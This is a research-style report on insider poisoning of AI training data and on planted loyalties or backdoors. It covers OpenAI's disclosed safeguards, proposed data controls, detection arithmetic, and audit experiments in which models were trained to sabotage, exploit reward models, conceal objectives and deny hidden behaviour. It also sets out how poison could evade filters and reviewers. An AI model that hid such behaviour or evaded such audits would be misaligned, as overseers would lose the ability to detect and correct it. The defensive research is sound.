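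OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of models that use tools. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards. This monitoring might flag an insider who asked an AI agent to alter a dataset, but if the insider had permission to alter it, the agent's actions might look authorised.

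OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to proceed, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because engineers cannot yet argue about AI models as rigorously as about aircraft.

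The guidelines call for people and agents to inspect training datasets. They also call for tamper-proof records, for instance in storage where no one can change a file once it is saved. However, The Indian Express describes these as records of what AI agents did, kept so that the agents cannot hide their actions and investigators have reliable evidence. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover a poisoned web page in pretraining or a contractor's conversation in fine-tuning.

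OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to public release. The company had also concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access, and had tested its sealed systems by having its strongest models try to break out of them. These measures all address what a model might do to the outside world, not what an engineer with authorised access might do inside the sealed systems.

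### What silence can and cannot show

A company that does not describe a check may not have one, or may have good reason not to disclose it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters confidential, because an attacker who does not know how they work will find it harder to get poisoned data past them. Outsiders would have difficulty telling a company that followed this advice from one that had done nothing.

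For OpenAI, the public record supports three different conclusions:

- **Disclosed:** the company protects training data as a critical asset, screens its staff and monitors them for unusual activity. It also recommends that developers review reinforcement learning datasets.
- **Disclosed for something else:** it requires approval by several people for access to model weights, and recommends write-once storage for the transcripts of AI agents.
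- **Not disclosed:** whether a second person must approve a change to a dataset, whether the company can trace a training batch back to the person who supplied each document, and whether any filter looks for a hidden loyalty.

The questions in the third group matter most here. A company could answer the first two without telling an attacker anything about its filters. The answers could differ between companies, so OpenAI's documents are weak evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

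Some opinion, but little hard evidence, suggests that the controls missing from developers' disclosures are also missing in practice. Forethought's January 2026 note on research directions describes three levels of protection. At the lowest, a company only audits its finished models. At the middle level, it also prevents anyone from swapping one model for another. At the highest, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into training. The note's author suspected that frontier companies did not yet prevent swaps, which would put them at the lowest level, but he described the note as rough, and it came before the changes at OpenAI.

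Disclosure can also make a company look better protected than it is, because the company may not be using a control it has published. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Readers could not have learned from OpenAI's policies that the model was unmonitored.

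Independent inspection would resolve more questions than another policy. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as offering them training data, source code and model checkpoints, as each evaluation requires. Apollo, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, will also see records of interventions in training. It will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

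A model with a planted loyalty would be working against its developers, so Apollo could find evidence of tampering. However, it will see only selected models and the training data that OpenAI considers relevant, and it will first examine whether training rewarded subversion, not whether an employee arranged it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to match Anthropic, which had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees.

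### Controls that would protect the data

Banerjee and Aarne propose controls on training data, most of which would hinder an engineer more than an executive. They connect only some of the controls directly to insiders, so much of what follows about whom the controls would stop is inferred from how each one works.

**Requiring approval by several people** would prevent anyone from changing a dataset or a filter alone. An engineer would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, who could later be a witness. The control does less against a contractor, who submits examples for others to accept anyway, and an executive might choose the second approver or declare an exception. The main drawback is delay, because data teams change their datasets often. Nobody can read a million new documents before approving them, so the approver would usually judge a description of the data, or the program that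 collected it. A batch could contain a few hundred planted documents even if its description were accurate.

With tamper-resistant storage, the developer keeps each dataset on a system where nobody can overwrite it, stores copies in several places, and regularly checks them using hashes, which are checksums that come out different if someone changes even one letter of a file. This protects against an engineer who alters a dataset after its approval, and makes it harder for an executive to destroy evidence. It doesn't protect against poison that was already there when the developer calculated the first hash, including any that a contractor wrote into the data. The developer also has to store old versions, and may have trouble deleting material it has good reason to remove, such as private information.

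Provenance records for web text would include the address and time of collection, and those for synthetic data would name the model that produced it. A separate log would list every filter and conversion applied afterwards. These records would let an investigator trace a bad document to its source, which may deter a contractor or engineer who knows this, but they would not prevent anyone from inserting the document. They are effective against an executive only if the executive cannot edit them.

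Such records need little storage if they cover only the data. The 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 take up about 130 terabytes at roughly 4 bytes each, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Banerjee and Aarne also consider a far more ambitious record that might include the model's parameters and other details after every adjustment. One copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 adjustments would take 200,000 terabytes, about 1,500 times as much as the data. They acknowledge that storage would be a major obstacle and that nobody has a solution that scales.

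A record of the approved data does not prove that the model trained on that data and nothing else. Training currently can't be repeated exactly, so two runs on identical data can produce different parameters even without tampering. An auditor who repeats the training and compares the results may therefore be unable to rule out foul play. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research on making training repeatable.

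A developer can test its filters by planting malicious examples that they ought to catch. If the examples get through, someone may have weakened or replaced the filters. The test is meant to catch an engineer who tampers with the filters, and would not detect a contractor whose malicious examples the filters were never able to recognise. Engineers should not know which samples to expect, because they could make sure that the filters caught those. Someone also has to remove every sample that gets through, or the developer will poison its own model. An executive could ignore the result unless it also went to someone independent.

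**Separation of teams.** Different people would build different filters, so that no single engineer understood the whole pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that people who cannot share information work more slowly and may build worse filters, and that the few who know the whole pipeline become more powerful. If one of those few is an executive who wants to poison the data, separation may help them by preventing everyone else from seeing what is wrong. It could also hinder an investigation, because investigators would have to follow a document from a training batch back through every team's work to find its author.

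An executive is the hardest case for all five controls because the people who operate the controls work for the executive. A record or test result would help if it went automatically to someone the executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent board member or an outside assessor. The board committee at OpenAI has the authority to ask for such records and results, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not commit the company to sending the committee records of changes to training data.

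Banerjee and Aarne expect lost productivity to discourage companies from adopting many of these measures, and want research to make them less of a nuisance. That burden alone may not stop them, though. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced compulsory monitoring, even though it adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. But OpenAI was responding to an actual attack, whereas nobody has shown a developer that an employee poisoned its data.

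Forethought's note is more optimistic about the timing. Its author thought it more likely than not that companies would keep tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems would by then be able to help build the infrastructure. He was more worried that very capable AI would arrive within a few years, before companies had done this work. They would then have to rely on auditing the finished model, which he expected to be insufficient in the end. He therefore wanted researchers to find out soon whether defenders can succeed without a complete record of the data, because companies that need one may have to start building it years in advance.

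## Calculations of what a data review would catch

A developer without a complete record of its data can still have people read a sample of it. Their chance of coming across a poisoned item depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, but a backdoor's success seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned items. The same 250 documents are therefore harder to find in a larger dataset and may work almost as well there.

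### Reading a random sample

Suppose a dataset holds *N* documents, *k* of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads *n* documents chosen at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so the chance that all of them are clean is about (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. When poison is rare, this is close to exp(−*nk*/*N*), and the chance of reading at least one poisoned document is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*nk*/*N*)

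The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document they read. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the reviewer must read about 3*N*/*k* documents. If one document in a thousand is poisoned, that means reading about 3,000, whether the dataset holds a million documents or a billion.

The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average length was 1,000 tokens. That assumed length is realistic for web text. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a public dataset from the company Essential AI, has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or just over 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of the 260 million documents were poisoned, reviewers would have to check about 3.1 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At three minutes per document and 1,800 working hours a year, that would take 87 people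 a year.

If the same 250 items are in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, finding one would take about 1,200 reviews, which one person could do in less than two weeks. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages from only 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Finding one of those among 100,000 would take 3,300 to 6,000 reviews, which is still manageable.

The most diluted training mixture in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiment was 3.125 per cent poison. A random sample of 100 conversations from it would contain about three poisoned ones on average, and would have a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one.

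The table extends the calculation to other sizes. The first row uses a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek-V4's, and the third row uses a typical fine-tuning set of 0.6 billion tokens. Both rows use 1,000 tokens per item. The 3,000 poisoned examples in the last row match the number of demonstrations that first taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to favour Russia.

| Dataset | Poisoned items | Reviews for a 95% chance | Reading time |
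|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 32 billion documents | 250 | 383 million | 10,600 person-years |
| Pretraining, 260 million documents | 250 | 3.1 million | 87 person-years |
| Fine-tuning, 600,000 examples | 250 | 7,200 | 360 hours |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 250 | 1,200 | 60 hours |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 3,000 | 100 | 5 hours |

Human reviewers are therefore unlikely to find poison in pretraining data, because the dataset is so large. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to review closely. Three people could read all 100,000 examples in a year, though examples with long worked reasoning would take longer. If a loyalty needs thousands of poisoned examples, reviewers would find them even more easily.

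A chance of detection well below 95 per cent may deter an insider who risks a career and possibly prosecution. For a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned items, a reviewer has to read only 42 of the 100,000 fine-tuning examples, but still about 110,000 of the 260 million pretraining documents.

### What happens when a machine reads everything

Software can process a whole pretraining corpus at a cost that is trivial for a large developer. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models that label documents by 18 properties, such as writing quality, commercial bias and safety. The 4-billion-parameter model needs about 10 hours on one graphics processor to label a million documents, so 260 million would take about 2,700 processor-hours. One run on 3,936 processors labelled roughly 500 million documents in three and a half hours. Essential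 AI used an even smaller model to label its 23.6 billion documents in about a week on 512 processors.

Neither project looked for poison, but a poison filter of similar size should cost about as much to run. Using a stronger model to read the documents would cost far more. *Organize the Web* (2025), a study of how to sort web pages by topic and format, calls it "extremely expensive" to label a web-scale corpus with a large language model. The study instead used a model with 405 billion parameters to label 80,000 pages, then trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate it. A developer that wanted a careful judgement on every document would also have to choose between paying for a large model to read them all and training a smaller one to imitate it.

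Suppose a filter flags 90 per cent of poisoned items (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones (its false-positive rate). Both rates are invented, and both would be good results. Each dataset below contains 250 poisoned items, of which the filter flags 225.

| Dataset | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Flags to read for a 95% chance of a real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
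| 32 billion documents | 225 | 32 million | 0.0007% | 426,000 |
| 260 million documents | 225 | 260,000 | 0.09% | 3,500 |
| 100,000 examples | 225 | 100 | 69% | 3 |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows. In the fine-tuning set, a person could read every flagged example in two days, and most of them would be poisoned. In the middle row, only about one flagged example in 1,160 is poisoned.

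The share of flags that are real follows from Bayes' theorem. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, it is

*rk* / (*rk* + *f*(*N* − *k*))

When poison is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the middle row, perfect recall would add 25 true flags but leave all 260,000 false ones. For half the flags to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 1.2 million. Whether people can follow up the flags therefore depends more on the base rate, the share of documents that are poisoned, than on recall.

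The same problem arises in detecting computer intrusions. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the alarm system caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. Poisoned documents in the 260-million-document case are about 20 times rarer than the intrusions in his example.

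Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. They had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each diluted mixture for how concerning they were as training data. At 12.5 per cent poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent one of three. The model gave its highest rating to two clean conversations each time. It therefore seems to have been about equally good at detecting poison in all three mixtures, and the share of correct flags fell because there was less poison to find.

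The monitor flagged two of about 90 clean conversations, a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, 260 million documents would produce more than 5 million false flags. This estimate is very rough, because it depends on six conversations in total and web pages are not chats, but it suggests that a rate of 0.1 per cent is optimistic for a general-purpose model with a simple prompt. The researchers do not report recall, the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them.

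### Deleting flags or investigating them

A filter with many false flags can still be useful, because the developer could delete everything it flags without reading any of it. In the middle row, this would remove 0.1 per cent of the dataset, far less than the third of its text pool that the Olmo 3 team left unused. About 25 poisoned documents would remain, and the gibberish backdoor failed even with 100. Recall matters most for deletion because it determines how many poisoned documents stay in the training data.

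Deleting flagged text has two drawbacks. False flags may fall mostly on one kind of text, so a filter that looks for political favouritism might delete much of the text the model would have learned about politics from. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding that standard rule-based filtering already removes 18 per cent of high-quality tokens. Deletion also doesn't identify who added the poison, so the engineer keeps the same access and can try again.

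To catch the engineer, someone has to read a sample of the flagged documents. The filter concentrates the poison by a factor of about *r*/*f*, here 900, so the sample can be much smaller than one drawn from the whole corpus. In the middle row, a reviewer would need to read about 3,500 flagged documents, about a month's work, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. Without the filter, the reviewer would need to read 3.1 million documents. At the scale of DeepSeek-V4, a reviewer would need to read 426,000 flagged documents for the same chance, which would take about 12 person-years.

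A second filter could reduce the work further. A large model is too expensive to run on the whole corpus but not on the 260,000 flagged documents. If it had the same recall and false-positive rate as the first filter, and the two made mistakes independently, it would leave about 200 poisoned documents and 260 clean ones. But the mistakes would probably overlap. The large model might well flag the same angry political essay that the small model wrongly flagged, and both might miss the same well-written poisoned document.

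### The estimate that even 99.9 per cent recall is too low

Banerjee and Aarne use a related calculation to argue that filters need extraordinary accuracy. They start with 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, for the same amount to get through. If it removes 99 per cent, the attacker needs 29 million. A hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would have 100 trillion tokens of training data, and the 287 million poisoned tokens would make up only 0.00029 per cent of it.

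The document length makes little difference. At Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens, the total would be 420 million, or 0.00042 per cent. The other assumptions matter more. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would still work in a dataset 385 times as large as any tested, and it concerns an attack that makes a model produce gibberish, not one that gives it a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they assumed a false-positive rate of zero, and that realistic filters would remove enough good text to make the model worse.

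They also treat each poisoned document as having an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. Real filters are unlikely to work like that, because documents that teach the same behaviour tend to resemble one another. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of the poisoned documents in a varied test set might still miss every example of one rare kind. An insider who used that kind would need only 250 documents.

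If the assumption does hold, the insider would also have to add about 250,000 documents instead of 250. At four bytes per token, 287 million tokens is about a gigabyte of text. An engineer could easily store that much but would struggle to explain it to a colleague who opened the file.

The extra documents are also much easier to find. At 1,000 tokens per document, the imagined corpus has 100 billion documents. Someone sampling it before filtering would need to read about 1.2 billion documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of 250 poisoned ones, but only 1.2 million to find one of 250,000. The filter would also flag nearly all of the 250,000. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of clean documents, it would add 100 million false flags, but one flag in 400 would still be real, and reading 1,200 flagged documents would give a 95 per cent chance of finding poison. A very accurate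 filter therefore forces the insider to leave a lot of evidence, but that evidence is wasted if the company deletes the flagged documents without reading any.

With a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, the same filter would make the attack impractical, because the insider would have to add 250,000 poisoned examples, more than tripling the size of the set. A filter with 90 per cent recall would still force the insider to add 2,500. Reading about 120 examples from the unfiltered set would then give a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one.

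### Poison that looks ordinary

All the sampling results so far assume that the reviewer recognises poison. That is reasonable for gibberish, and for a conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence. It is much less reasonable for one in which a café owner asks about suppliers and the assistant slightly prefers Pell & Sons. If the reviewer recognises a poisoned item with probability *q*, the formula becomes

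*P* = 1 − exp(−*qnk*/*N*)

A reviewer who recognises one poisoned item in ten has to read ten times as many items as one who recognises them all, about 12,000 of the 100,000 fine-tuning examples or 31 million of the 260 million documents. A reviewer who recognises one in a hundred has only a 92 per cent chance of noticing any poison, even after reading the whole fine-tuning set, and at one in a thousand the chance drops to 22 per cent. A small dataset is easier to read in full, but the chance of noticing poison after a full reading is 1 − exp(−*qk*), where *q* is the chance of recognising each poisoned item and *k* is the number of poisoned items, so it does not depend on the size of the dataset.

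For some poison, *q* may be practically zero. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge could not filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. In such a case, reading more examples or having more people read them would not help.

Reviewers who suspect subtle poison will also suspect innocent text. Many honest examples recommend a product, so a reviewer who flagged every recommendation would have a false-positive rate far above 0.1 per cent.

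Counting how often names appear in a dataset can sometimes reveal poisoning that a reviewer would miss by reading individual examples. No single recommendation of Pell & Sons is suspicious, but 250 of them are if a dataset of that size would normally mention the firm five times. A search for company names would show the excess without anyone judging the answers. The method works less well for a famous principal. If 10,000 documents already mention a politician, chance would shift the number by 100 or so in either direction, and a busy news month would shift it by much more, so another 250 might pass unnoticed. The reviewer must also think to count the right thing, which is difficult if the loyalty concerns a kind of situation rather than a name.

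### Poison that arrives in one batch

The formula assumes that poisoned items are scattered at random, but those from a contractor or an engineer may well arrive in a single delivery. If provenance records connect each item to its source, the reviewer needs to find only one poisoned item and can then read the rest of that delivery. Lamerton and Roger similarly argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation.

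Records also let a reviewer choose where to look. Suppose automatic crawlers collected nearly all of the 260 million documents and employees added 100,000 by hand. A reviewer worried about insiders can sample only those 100,000. If all 250 poisoned documents are among them, the number of reviews needed falls from 3.1 million to 1,200, the same as for the fine-tuning set. This works only if the records are accurate, and it would miss an engineer who had altered what the crawler collected.

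Knowing which delivery each document came from helps even more with false flags. If the 260 million documents came in 260,000 deliveries of 1,000 each, and one delivery contained all 250 poisoned documents, the filter with 90 per cent recall would flag about 226 documents in that delivery and, on average, one in each of the others. If false flags fell at random, the chance that even one clean delivery had ten or more would be about 3 per cent. A reviewer who looked only at deliveries with at least ten flags would therefore probably have just one to read. Without the delivery records, the reviewer would have to find the same 225 true flags among 260,000 false ones.

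In practice, false flags cluster in certain deliveries. A delivery of posts from an extremist forum might have hundreds, so the reviewer would also have to read several innocent deliveries, but that is still far less work than checking 260,000 separate documents. A larger difficulty is that developers normally shuffle documents before training, which scatters the poison from one delivery across the whole run. A reviewer who has only the shuffled data would still have to do the 3.1 million reviews.

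## Experiments on finding poisoned data and compromised models

A reviewer who reads enough documents will eventually come across a poisoned one, but they also have to recognise it. Researchers have done only small-scale tests of whether AI models can detect poisoned training data. They have done much more work on finished models, trying to uncover a hidden behaviour without knowing beforehand what it is.

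### Rating conversations for concern

Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each diluted training mixture. In a very short prompt, they asked the model to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5, without mentioning poison, politicians or loyalty. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned. The last two columns, calculated from those counts, give the range of true rates that would fit the result and the chance of doing at least as well by picking the same number of conversations at random.

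| Poison fraction | Rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | 95% interval | Chance of matching this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 36–92% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 23–88% | 1 in 450 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 6–79% | 1 in 11 |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that this kind of monitoring reliably identifies poisoned samples. The first two rows show that Haiku did much better than chance, but the third is too weak to show even that. Fifteen flagged conversations are also far too few to establish reliability. The researchers did not report recall, the share of poisoned conversations that Haiku flagged, although they knew which conversations were poisoned and could have calculated it.

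The lowest fraction of poisoned data in the test was about 20,000 times that in Souly and colleagues' largest training run, where 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the data. Only about one in 6,000 random samples of 100 documents from that run would contain a poisoned document, so Haiku would almost never have had anything to find.

Much of the poisoned data was also easy to recognise because it showed an assistant encouraging violence or sabotage. Haiku could flag such a conversation without identifying which politician would benefit.

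This kind of review seems unable to catch some poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that poisoned fine-tuning data still gave models a hidden preference after 11 data-level defences, although audits of the finished models sometimes detected a problem. A developer with such data would have to rely on provenance records or tests of the model.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

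The search changes once somebody has noticed a bad behaviour, because an investigator can then ask which training examples caused it. Researchers call this data attribution. Suppose a model recommends Pell & Sons to a café owner for no good reason. The investigator calculates the gradient of the model's error on that answer, which shows how each parameter affects the error, and does the same for every training example. If *g*ₐ is the gradient for the answer and *g*ₑ the gradient for one example, a training step on that example changes the error on the answer by roughly

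−η (*g*ₐ · *g*ₑ)

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is large and positive, and training on the example made the answer more likely. The examples with the largest products are the suspects.

Calculating the gradient for an example takes about as much computation as training on it once. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus would therefore take about as much computation as repeating the pretraining, unless the investigator first narrowed the search, for instance to documents that mention the firm. A fine-tuning set is thousands of times smaller, so computation is not an obstacle.

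Accuracy is the greater difficulty. The calculation normally uses the finished model's parameters, which differ from those the model had when it trained on the example. Honest articles about marmalade would also score highly. If thousands of examples each contributed a little to the loyalty, none might stand out. No published test appears to have measured how accurately data attribution finds the examples behind a planted loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's models would suit such a test, because the researchers know which conversations were poisoned.

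### Questioning loyal models

Lamerton and Roger also ran black-box audits of their finished models. They tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty:

- asking it directly
- writing the first words of its answer, so that it had to continue them
- doing the same in a notepad that the model might treat as private
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text
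- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

Each technique used ten handwritten prompts, each tried three times. This gave 150 answers per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers checked each apparent success by hand.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Three diluted models |
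|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0–0.7% |
| Both the principal and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0.7–4.0% |

Seven loyal models, including the version trained without contrasting examples, gave 3,150 answers at the first three levels. None of those answers revealed the loyalty, even at the third level, where the auditor knew which kind of user would activate it.

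When the auditor knows the principal, a rate of about 5 per cent means that 50 independent answers would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one that reveals the loyalty. But models under this sort of pressure often invent a secret loyalty to satisfy the questioner. Lamerton and Roger knew the truth, so they could discard the inventions and count an answer only if it matched the real principal, condition and behaviour. An auditor who did not know the truth would have no easy way to tell which confessions were real, but might follow up a partial admission that the researchers counted as a failure.

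The automated tester Petri did little better. At the first four levels, its scores for the loyal models were hard to distinguish from those for the original Qwen models. A comparison at the fifth level was more useful. The researchers replaced the principal's name with those of four other politicians, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher for its real principal on three of Petri's four measures. The five questioning techniques also succeeded more often for the real principal, in 18 per cent of 50 answers, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the others.

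An auditor could therefore test a list of possible principals and conditions and look for one that stands out. If the list had 100 principals and 50 conditions, for example, running 20 conversations for each combination would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the likeliest candidates. For an insider plot, the list of principals might be short, since a company's leaders, investors and government are obvious candidates. It is much harder to list the situations in which a loyalty might show.

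These failures do not mean that the models were good at keeping secrets, because the loyalty appeared in only about half of Petri's conversations even when Petri had full information about it, and almost never in the diluted models. A model might also be unable to describe a habit it learned purely from demonstrations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that most models trained on demonstrations did not reliably admit their hidden behaviour, even before being trained to deny it, while models trained on documents describing the behaviour often admitted it.

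### Audits that found the hidden behaviour

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known success, a game in which four teams investigated an Anthropic model without knowing what was wrong with it. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit systematic mistakes in the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and not to admit doing so.

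The three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to access to the training data. But the fourth team also lacked the weights, so the game alone cannot show how much each kind of access contributed.

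A planted loyalty would probably be harder to find than the objective in the game. The game's training data included documents that described the behaviour, so a team searching the data could find something close to an explanation, which an insider would have no reason to supply. The objective also affected ordinary answers, so the teams could notice oddities without having to guess a narrow trigger. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others can try their methods on it.

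A team cannot repeat an auditing game once it has learned the answer, so *AuditBench* used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The agent examined each of the 56 models many times with different tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Three of the techniques that Lamerton and Roger used hardly changed this rate when the agent had to write its own prompts. When a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, the rate rose to 51.6 per cent for supplying the start of the answer, 53.2 per cent for having the model write the user's messages, and 58.0 per cent for having it continue plain text. Lamerton and Roger used only ten handwritten prompts per technique, so their results may understate what black-box questioning can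 do.

One behaviour in *AuditBench* was giving only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and tools that examined the model's internal workings did not help. But when a tool had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The messages revealed what triggered the behaviour because the model was imitating its training data. The same method could reveal a loyalty that depends on who the user is.

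Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of attempts on models that learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. The average across all tools was 22.2 per cent on models that learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from demonstrations. Because the agent was not penalised for wrong guesses, these rates do not measure how many false leads a real auditor would have to check.

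Anthropic has also tested the auditing procedure it uses before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two benign versions. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

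Petri's overall reports pointed to only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the averages obscured those flags because all five models sometimes misbehaved. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This is the base-rate problem again, but a person solved it in an afternoon because there were thousands of conversations to sift rather than millions of documents.

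The test was easy because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage and the auditor knew to look for it. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with a model whose harmful actions look like honest mistakes, because no single conversation would be incriminating. An auditor would have to compare averages over many tasks. For example, an auditor who already suspected a slant towards Pell & Sons could easily test for it by swapping the firm's name with a competitor's in hundreds of otherwise identical requests.

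### Looking inside the model

White-box methods can avoid the need to provoke the behaviour. Many of them use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a simple method, a linear probe, on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

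According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes achieved an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers could build the probes without the trigger, using the difference in activations between general pairs of contrasting texts.

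However, the probe reacts only when the model is about to misbehave, so it will detect nothing if an auditor never happens to use the trigger. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one for release. Even then, misbehaviour might be so rare that most of an excellent probe's alarms would be false.

Later experiments suggest that a probe can also fail because it tests for the wrong property. The experiments used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless language-switching backdoors during pretraining. A Latin phrase makes the 8-billion-parameter model continue an English text in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that language probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defender searching those layers for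 early signs of French would have found none.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a more successful search of Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can often interpret. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from similar prompts almost perfectly, and disabling selected features suppressed the switch. But the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the features, so their method can explain a known backdoor but was not shown to find an unknown one.

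Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did without the trigger. They took a clean public model and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts hardly ever involve the hidden behaviour, so the copy learns how the suspect normally works but not what it hides. They then gave both models new prompts and measured the gap between them for each prompt *x*:

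*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖ *h*_copy(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*) ‖

Here *h* is the activations in one layer, and the sum is over the layers. A large gap means the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. The gap is also larger than usual for prompts that only resemble the trigger, so an auditor might find the right kind of prompt by accident.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this gap and scored the top ten of each ranking. A score of 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first, and a random order scores between 0.01 and 0.02. Eight models with backdoors scored between 0.30 and 0.74 with a version of the gap that compares only the direction of the activations.

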